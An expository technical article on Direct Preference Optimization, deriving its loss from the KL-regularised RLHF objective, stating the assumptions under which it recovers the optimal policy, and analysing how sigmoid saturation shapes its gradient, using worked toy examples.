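# Direct Preference Optimization: its loss, the saturation of its sigmoid, and its relation to KL-regularised reinforcement learning

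## Preference data, reward models and the KL penalty

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO drops the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, with a loss derived from the objective that RLHF maximises. The sigmoid in the DPO loss, the reference model and the constant β all come from RLHF.

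### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives π(y|x), the probability that the model answers x with exactly y. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. RLHF treats the model as a policy and the whole response as one action, so each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward.

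As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and a model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People like C best and A least, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Real models spread their probability over vastly more responses, but the formulas are the same.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses, often written by people. It is maximum-likelihood estimation: it looks for the parameters that make the examples as probable as possible, by minimising

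L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)]

averaged over the examples. If six in ten of the examples for the toy prompt are A, three are B and one is C, the loss is lowest at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model copies the frequencies, and the fact that C is the best response plays no part. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave this as a reason to look beyond SFT. Maximum likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it rewards a model for imitating the poor demonstrations along with the good ones.

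### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an excellent one. A preference dataset therefore consists of triples: a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To save money, most comparisons were given to only one labeller, so each label is usually a single noisy sample of what labellers prefer.

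The Bradley–Terry model is the usual account of that noise. It gives each response a positive strength and sets the probability of preferring one to another equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(y1), gives

P(y1 preferred to y2) = e^r(y1) / (e^r(y1) + e^r(y2)) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In the toy case people prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time. The third figure follows from the other two, because under Bradley–Terry the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds and gaps add up. That is a substantive assumption about people, and real preferences need not obey it.

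(The 73% for a gap of 1 and the 73% agreement between labellers are different quantities. Two independent labellers who each side with the majority view 84% of the time will agree with each other on about 73% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, that would mean a typical reward gap of roughly 1.6.)

Only the difference in rewards enters the formula. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 for A, B and C give the same predicted preferences as 0, 1 and 2, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, along with a second lemma that the constant does not affect which policy is best. Because a policy's probabilities sum to one, adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to the expected reward of every policy and does not change their ranking. The derivation of the DPO loss depends on this freedom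 to shift rewards by a constant. Multiplying the rewards does change the predicted preferences. For example, doubling them turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Its loss is the negative log-probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the observed labels:

L_R = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

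Like SFT, this is maximum likelihood, but applied to choices between responses rather than to the responses themselves. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. DPO uses the same loss with a different expression in place of r.

### The three stages of RLHF

Others copied InstructGPT's three-stage training method. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then fitted a reward model to rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The fine-tuned model responded to them, the reward model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model based on the scores.

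That last stage maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π.

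The constant β sets the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the toy case, with the original probabilities as the reference, three policies compare as follows (logarithms are natural throughout).

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
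| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

At β = 1, putting all the probability on the best response scores worse than not training, and the mixture scores highest. At β = 0.1, the order reverses.

Training uses reinforcement learning because a response is a string of discrete sampled tokens, and no gradient passes through the sampling from the reward to the policy's parameters. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In outline, the current policy generates a batch of responses, and each is scored as its reward minus β times its log-ratio. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. PPO then raises the probability of responses that scored above the prediction and lowers the probability of those that scored below it, with a limit on how much any one update can change the policy. The policy then generates a new batch,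 and the cycle repeats.

### Why the penalty is there

A reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are reliable only for responses like those in the set. Training a policy for a high score selects, among other things, for responses that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but a different β for each, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers judged them less favourably than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

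One over-optimised policy wrote the same summary, with the nouns changed, for posts about taking up gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a broken fridge, and the reward model scored it highly. In each version somebody "stubbornly" does something, followed by three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting", some swearing and a plea that includes "pls".

The penalty also guards against collapse onto a few responses, as those summaries also show. This can happen even with a perfect reward model. If C has the highest reward, any probability left on A or B lowers the average, so the policy with the highest expected reward always answers C. *SuperHF* (2023) notes that, for language models in general, the optimum without a KL term can put all its probability on one sequence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and adds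 that the KL term only opposes the reward term's constant pressure towards collapse, so β has to be tuned.

An identity shows how the opposition works:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)].

Here H is the entropy, which is large when a policy spreads its probability widely, and the second term is large when the policy's responses are probable under the reference. The penalty therefore rewards both. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this identity to prove that the best policy under the penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference allows, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The guarantee is correct but weak. At β = 0.1 the best policy in the toy case gives C more than 99.9% of the probability, so a user would hardly ever see A or B.

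In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain the optimisation, still present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, while many alternatives have fallen out of use.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer. For distributions P and Q the definition is

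KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

so the distribution named first supplies the weights. Take a prompt with two possible responses to which the reference gives 0.5 each, and a policy that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.64, while KL(π_ref‖π) is 1.61. If the policy drops the second response completely, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to log 2, about 0.69, but KL(π_ref‖π) becomes infinite.

With the roles exchanged, the reference gives 0.99 and 0.01, the policy gives 0.5 each, and KL(π‖π_ref) becomes 1.61. RLHF uses this direction, known as the reverse KL. It penalises a policy heavily for producing what the reference almost never produces, and only lightly for giving up what the reference does produce.

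SFT minimises the forward KL instead. Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals KL(data‖π) plus the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on π. This KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, so the model has to cover every response in it. By contrast, a policy under the reverse KL can drop responses. In the toy case, it can give zero probability to A, the most common response, for a penalty of 0.92β.

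*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the KL divergence during reinforcement learning of language models, and found that raising β shrank the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), drastically while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), fell much more slowly. A small KL(π‖π_ref) is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept the reference's range of responses. Whether the lost range matters depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematical reasoning. The reverse KL gave better results, probably because the forward KL kept the policy more random than mathematics calls for. The result might well be different for a model that writes stories.

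### What the pipeline cost

RLHF took much less computation than pretraining. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. But that was still about twelve times the 4.9 petaflop/s-days used for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a far smaller model, with 6.7 billion parameters, in addition to thousands of hours of labelling.

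The complexity of the training setup was the bigger obstacle. PPO in this form involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value function. The policy has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow, and each stage can fail separately. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups outside the large companies were then struggling to reproduce the pipeline at all, and that most openly available "aligned" models had only been through SFT.

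Rafailov and colleagues proposed removing the separate reward model, the value function and the sampling during training. Their method, DPO, uses ordinary gradient descent to minimise a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as in SFT. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-penalised objective. DPO still needs the frozen reference model to compute log-ratios, and it does not remove the cost of labelling comparisons.

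## Deriving the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective

A short formula gives the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, but nobody can evaluate it for a real language model because it contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this sum cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A preference dataset consists entirely of such comparisons, so the DPO loss follows in a few lines of algebra.

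### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x, and suppose the policy can give its possible responses any probabilities at all. The reward term and the KL term are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one expectation:

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y sampled from π.

Taking out a factor of −β and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) gives

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

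This is nearly a KL divergence. The obstacle is the denominator. The numbers π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) are positive, but they don't add up to one. Their sum is called the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The denominator in J(π) is therefore Z(x) π*(y|x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the average:

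J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x).

Only the first term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. (Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, setting t = π*/π and averaging over π shows that −KL(π‖π*) is at most zero.) So the best policy is π*, its score is β log Z(x), and any other policy scores lower by β KL(π‖π*). An unrestricted policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, so π* also maximises the average over prompts.

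π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is the calculation for the toy prompt, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by exp(r/β), β = 1 | 0.600 | 0.815 | 0.739 | Z = 2.154 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.2785 | 0.3785 | 0.3430 | 1 |
| Multiplied by exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | 0.600 | 2.217 | 5.460 | Z = 8.277 |
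| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.0725 | 0.2678 | 0.6597 | 1 |

At β = 1 the best possible score is log 2.154, or 0.7675. The mixture of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which scored 0.76 earlier, falls short by 0.0042, which is also its KL divergence from π*. The policy that always answers C scored −0.30 and falls short by 1.07, which is −log 0.3430.

The formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to Peters and Schaal's work on reward-weighted regression for robot control (2007), Peng and colleagues' work on advantage-weighted regression (2019), and two papers on fine-tuning language models, by Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls π* by its traditional name, the Gibbs distribution.

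π* is hard to use even though its formula is known, because Z(x) has a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Even a rough estimate of Z takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning does not need Z because the original form of J(π) uses only sampled responses, their rewards and their log-ratios.

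### Solving for the reward

The formula for π* turns a reward function into a policy. It also works in reverse. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt.

In the toy case at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.7675, 0.2325 and 1.2325. Adding β log Z = 0.7675 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are −1.0567, −0.0567 and 0.9433, and β log Z is 1.0567. The two policies are very different, but both encode the same rewards up to a constant.

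Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as the soft value function of the reference policy, a kind of average reward in which high rewards count for more. It lies between the ordinary average under the reference, here 0.5, and the highest available reward, here 2, and it moves towards the highest reward as β shrinks. It is also the threshold that a response's reward must exceed for the optimal policy to make that response more probable than the reference does. B has a reward of 1, so its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.379 at β = 1, where the threshold is 0.77, and falls to 0.268 at β = 0.5, where the threshold is 1.06. B's reward is the same in both cases, but at the lower β more of the probability goes to C.

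The derivation so far does not involve human preferences, so the relation between reward and policy holds for any reward function. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) makes this point in order to replace Bradley–Terry with preference models that allow ties.

### Why Z cancels

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that people prefer y1 to y2 is σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)). Inserting the expression for r puts β log Z(x) into both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

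P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(β log(π*(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π*(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x))).

The sum over 10^470 responses has cancelled, leaving the probabilities of two responses under two policies, which a language model can compute easily.

The cancellation holds in the toy example. The implicit reward of C minus that of A is 1.2325 − (−0.7675) = 2 at β = 1 and 0.9433 − (−1.0567) = 2 at β = 0.5. Both equal the true reward gap, which gives a preference for C over A of σ(2) ≈ 88%. The gaps between B and A and between C and B are 1 at both values of β, so B is preferred to A, and C to B, with probability σ(1) ≈ 73%.

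The β log Z(x) terms cancel only if both responses answer the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt, so comparing responses to two different prompts would leave β log Z(x1) − β log Z(x2) in the formula. The preference model must also depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If people instead rated responses one at a time, approving each with probability σ(r), Z would stay in the formula.

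### From the identity to a loss

So far π* has been a fixed but unknown policy, and the equation for P is a true statement about it if people follow Bradley–Terry. The last step is statistical. It puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π*, and treats the result as that policy's prediction of how people will label each pair. The difference inside the sigmoid is the margin,

m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

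and σ(m) is the predicted probability of the label that people actually gave. Maximum likelihood then chooses the policy that makes the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising

L_DPO = −E[log σ(m)].

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss L_R with the implicit reward in place of r. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people often miss this and think DPO trains a policy instead of a reward model. It does both, because the policy's log-ratios are the reward model. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

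The loss for each pair is computed from four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference. Each is a sum of token log-probabilities, which a model computes in one pass over existing text, so DPO generates no text during training. The reference is frozen, so its two log-probabilities never change, and Lambert points out that computing them in advance can halve peak memory use. Rafailov and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

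Training starts from the reference policy, where every log-ratio and margin is zero, so every prediction is 50% and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. In the toy case, suppose the data contain the three possible pairs equally often and people label them as Bradley–Terry predicts. At β = 1, the average loss under π* is 0.510. No policy can achieve a lower loss, because labellers disagree and their labels can't be predicted with certainty. Moving further from the reference than π* raises the loss again. For example, the policy that is optimal for β = 0.5 has margins of 2, 2 and 4 when measured with β = 1. Its predictions of 88%, 88% and 98% are overconfident, and its loss is 0.608.

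### Where the KL penalty went

L_DPO has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. β determines how far the policy has to move from the reference model to account for a given preference. A 73% preference corresponds to a margin of 1 whatever the value of β, but that margin requires the two log-ratios to differ by 1/β, which is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1.

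In DPO, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, but the distance the optimal policy moves also depends on how strong the preferences are. Lambert's statement that β sets the KL distance explicitly is therefore true only for fixed preferences. Rewards enter the optimal policy only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the toy case, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference is 0.30 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5. If people were indifferent between A, B and C, it would be zero at any β.

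The same reasoning explains an odd feature of the toy optimum. At β = 1 the best policy answers B more often than C, 37.9% of the time against 34.3%, although C has the higher reward and people prefer it 73% of the time. Rewriting the optimum in terms of odds shows why:

π*(y1|x)/π*(y2|x) = (π_ref(y1|x)/π_ref(y2|x)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the probability that people prefer y1 to y2. The reference makes C a third as likely as B, and preference odds of 2.7 to 1 are not quite enough to overcome that. C overtakes B only when β drops below 0.91. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the general point that the DPO loss concerns changes relative to the reference, and a response whose probability has risen relative to another's may still be the less probable of the two. As the toy case shows, this can happen even when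 training has worked perfectly.

### Why the substitution loses no reward function

A separate reward model can output any numbers. An implicit reward is more constrained, because it comes from a probability distribution. Since π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) has to add up to one over all responses, an implicit reward always satisfies

Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

In other words, its Z is exactly 1. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 do not satisfy this condition, because their Z is 2.154 at β = 1. The constraint might seem to rule out some preference patterns that an ordinary reward model could represent.

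Writing the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), without the β log Z(x) term, only fixes an arbitrary constant in the rewards. This constant affects neither the predicted preferences (Lemma 1 in the DPO paper) nor the best policy (Lemma 2). Lemma 2 follows from the formula for π*, because adding a constant f(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a constant, which may vary with the prompt. For the toy prompt, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) and (−0.7675, 0.2325, 1.2325) are all equivalent.

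Theorem 1 of the DPO paper is that every equivalence class of reward functions contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Any reward function r in the class can be written as β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x), where π_r is the optimal policy for r. Subtracting β log Z(x) leaves β log(π_r/π_ref), which is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

Each equivalence class also contains only one reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Summing over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are the same.

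Counting degrees of freedom leads to the same conclusion. The three rewards have two degrees of freedom, since they are defined only up to an additive constant, and the three probabilities also have two, since they must sum to one. DPO picks out exactly one member of the class for each β, and the two sets of implicit rewards for the toy prompt show that this member changes with β.

The theorem requires β to be positive and the reference to give every response some probability. If π_ref(y|x) were zero, π*(y|x) would be zero too, however high the reward. Language models formally meet the second condition because their output layer gives every token a positive probability, though the product of these probabilities is tiny for most strings of text. A more important limit is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable probability distribution exists, not that a particular neural network can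 represent it.

### Rankings of more than two responses

When labellers rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to the whole ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller first picks the best response, choosing each with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For the toy prompt, the probability of the ranking C, B, A is

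e²/(1 + e + e²) × e/(1 + e) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

With two responses, the product has a single factor and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z also cancels here, because inserting the expression for r multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same power of Z(x). The DPO loss for a ranking is then the negative logarithm of the product, with implicit rewards in place of r. Lambert reports that practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one.

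### What the derivation proves

The algebra shows that π* predicts people's preferences correctly. To conclude that DPO finds π*, one also has to show that no other policy has an equally low loss. Suppose people prefer y1 to y2 with probability p, and the policy predicts a probability of q. With unlimited labels, the average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p),

where KL(p‖q) compares two biased coins and the entropy H(p) does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality again, the minimum is at q = p. Wills and colleagues put the result in terms of log-odds: the best prediction inside the sigmoid is log(p/(1 − p)). Under Bradley–Terry that is the true reward gap, so at the minimum every margin equals the corresponding gap. The margins determine all the log-ratios for a prompt up to a common constant, and the requirement that probabilities add up to one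 determines the constant. The policy is therefore π*.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) state in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, over a whole dataset, DPO minimises a sum of such KL terms, one per pair of responses, each weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If some policy in the class being trained has the true reward as its implicit reward, all the terms can reach zero together, and the weights don't affect the optimum. For example, collecting ten times as many labels for A against B as for B against C would not change it.

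DPO does not need to sample from the policy, because the optimal policy satisfies the identity between log-ratios and preferences for every pair of responses. Any sufficiently broad set of pairs will therefore identify the optimal policy, so DPO can average over the pairs in the dataset instead of over the policy's own responses, as RLHF does.

This proves that, under five assumptions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the one that maximises the KL-penalised objective for people's true reward function.

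1. **Preferences follow Bradley–Terry.** Wills and colleagues show that this holds exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of responses. In the toy case they are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and −2 for A over C.
2. **The policy is unrestricted.** Gopalan and colleagues call such a policy tabular, as if a table held a separate entry for every response to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer parameters than that table would have entries. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows in a simplified case that, under constraints on the policy, RLHF minimises KL(π‖π*) and DPO minimises KL(π*‖π), so the two can settle on different policies.
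3. **The data include every response that π* might produce.** *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the loss leaves the probabilities of missing responses arbitrary. If no pair included C, the labels would fix only the ratio of B to A, at 1.36 for β = 1, and the loss would be the same whether C had a probability of 1% or 90%. People do not have to compare every pair, though. Labels for A against B and B against C are enough, since the gap between A and C follows from the other two.
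4. **Labels are unlimited.** With finite data, the observed share of people who prefer one response to another differs from the true probability, and the fitted margins inherit the error.
5. **Training reaches the minimum of the loss.** In practice people often stop somewhere else on purpose. In experiments with a known reward model, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data was usually not the one with the highest reward.

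*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves much the same theorem for a single pair, assuming that the preference probabilities are known and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the model being trained is sufficiently expressive.

Fewer assumptions are needed to show that DPO is equivalent to the two-stage pipeline run on the same dataset, which fits a reward model by minimising L_R and then finds the best policy for that reward model. L_DPO is L_R after a change of variables, so if r minimises L_R, its optimal policy π_r minimises L_DPO, and the converse also holds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proves this for a slightly more general loss. The argument works for a finite number of labels, provided L_R has a minimum, and even if people's preferences violate Bradley–Terry, because both methods then fit the same wrong model to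 the same labels. It still requires an unrestricted policy and reward model, and full optimisation in both methods. Noisy labels and a poor preference model are therefore reasons to doubt both DPO and RLHF, while the limits of real networks and training can make their results differ.

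## Why the sigmoid saturates and what this does to the gradient

The policy would reach the minimum of the DPO loss if training ran to completion, and the gradient determines how it gets there and which pairs move it. Each pair contributes to a training step in proportion to a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

### The gradient of the loss

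The loss on one pair is −log σ(m). By the chain rule, its gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, times the gradient of the margin with respect to the policy's parameters. The sigmoid has slope σ(m)σ(−m), so the first factor is

d(−log σ(m))/dm = −σ(m)σ(−m)/σ(m) = −σ(−m).

The reference stays fixed during training, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the second factor:

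∇m = β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. The weight σ(−m) equals 1 − σ(m), the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the opposite label. If the policy predicts a label with 88% confidence, the pair's weight is 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as a measure of how wrongly the implicit rewards order the pair. (The appendix of their paper prints the formula with σ(m) in place of σ(−m), which would give the most weight to the pairs already learned. The version in the main text is correct.)

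The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight, which depends on the margin measured relative to that model. The weight multiplies both terms in the brackets. As a result, if a pair reaches a large margin only because the rejected response has become very improbable, the push to make the chosen response more probable also fades, even if that response's probability has not risen.

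### Where the weight vanishes

| Margin m | Predicted probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Weight, σ(−m) | Slope of the sigmoid, σ(m)σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Saturation means the weight shrinks toward zero as the margin m becomes large and positive. For large m, the weight is close to e^(−m), so it falls to a tenth with every further 2.3 units of margin, though it never reaches exactly zero.

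The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, but the loss flattens only when m is large and positive. At m = −5 the sigmoid has almost no slope, yet the pair's gradient weight is still 0.993. This is because differentiating log σ(m) divides the sigmoid's slope by σ(m), which is also tiny when the pair is badly misordered. If DPO maximised σ(m) directly, such a pair would have almost no influence on training.

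The slope of the loss, which has magnitude σ(−m), is easy to confuse with the slope of the sigmoid, σ(m)σ(−m). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives both and shows that σ(m)σ(−m) is the curvature of the loss, or the rate at which the gradient weight σ(−m) falls as the margin m grows. *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) correctly describes this curvature as vanishing at both ends. Wang's follow-up, *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (2026), infers from the same expression that the gradient decays exponentially as log-ratios grow. This is right for large positive margins, where σ(m) is close to 1 and the two quantities nearly coincide, but at large negative margins the curvature vanishes while the gradient weight stays close to 1.

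The gradient behaves differently when taken with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show in *3D-Properties* that for β below 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. A small change in a tiny probability is a large change in its logarithm, so converting a derivative with respect to the log-probability into one with respect to the probability divides it by the probability. But a language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the network's raw scores and rescales the results. Differentiating through the softmax multiplies by the probability again, which cancels the division, so the gradient with respect to the scores still shrinks with σ(−m).

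### What the weight does within a batch

Training starts from the reference model, so every margin is zero and, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* notes, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. This holds even for a pair whose chosen response is a billion times less probable than its rejected one under the reference, so the initial weights give no information about which pairs will be hard. The weights separate only as some margins grow faster than others.

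When the policy equals the reference, the original DPO loss is 0.693 and its slope is half of the maximum. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho suggests instead that this loss would be close to zero there, leaving little to learn. Cho analyses a version of DPO with the loss max(0, −m), which is zero at that point.

Later in training, the weights shift the gradient towards pairs that the policy has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs. If 60 of them had a margin of 5 and the other four had a margin of zero, the 60 learned pairs would have a combined weight of 0.40, and the four unlearned pairs, 6% of the batch, would have a combined weight of 2, or 83% of the total.

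This emphasis on unlearned pairs can be useful. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored preference pairs by how far the model's implicit margin fell short of the margin given by a separate reward model. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B performed better when trained on the highest-scoring 40% of pairs than when trained on pairs chosen by either margin alone or at random.

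In the same experiment, the reward model scored one wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin of −5.5 favoured the correct answer. DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.996, because the weight is high whenever the policy strongly disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore used the absolute value of each margin in their score, which ranked the mislabelled pair below average.

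### The two roles of β

β appears in the gradient twice. It multiplies the whole expression, so at the start of training each pair's coefficient is β/2. It also appears inside the weight, as part of the margin. To reach a margin of 5, the difference between the two log-ratios must grow to 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 1, 10 nats at β = 0.5 and 50 nats at β = 0.1.

A change of 50 nats multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 5 × 10²¹, but the change per token is modest. If both responses have 100 tokens and share the change equally, each token of the chosen response becomes about 28% more probable on average, and each token of the rejected one about 22% less probable.

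Raising β increases a pair's gradient coefficient, βσ(−m), when the difference in log-ratios is small but reduces it when the difference is large, because β both multiplies the sigmoid and scales the margin m inside it. The coefficient is larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1 while the difference is below about 5 nats, and smaller beyond that. At 20 nats, it is 0.012 for β = 0.1 and 0.00002 for β = 0.5.

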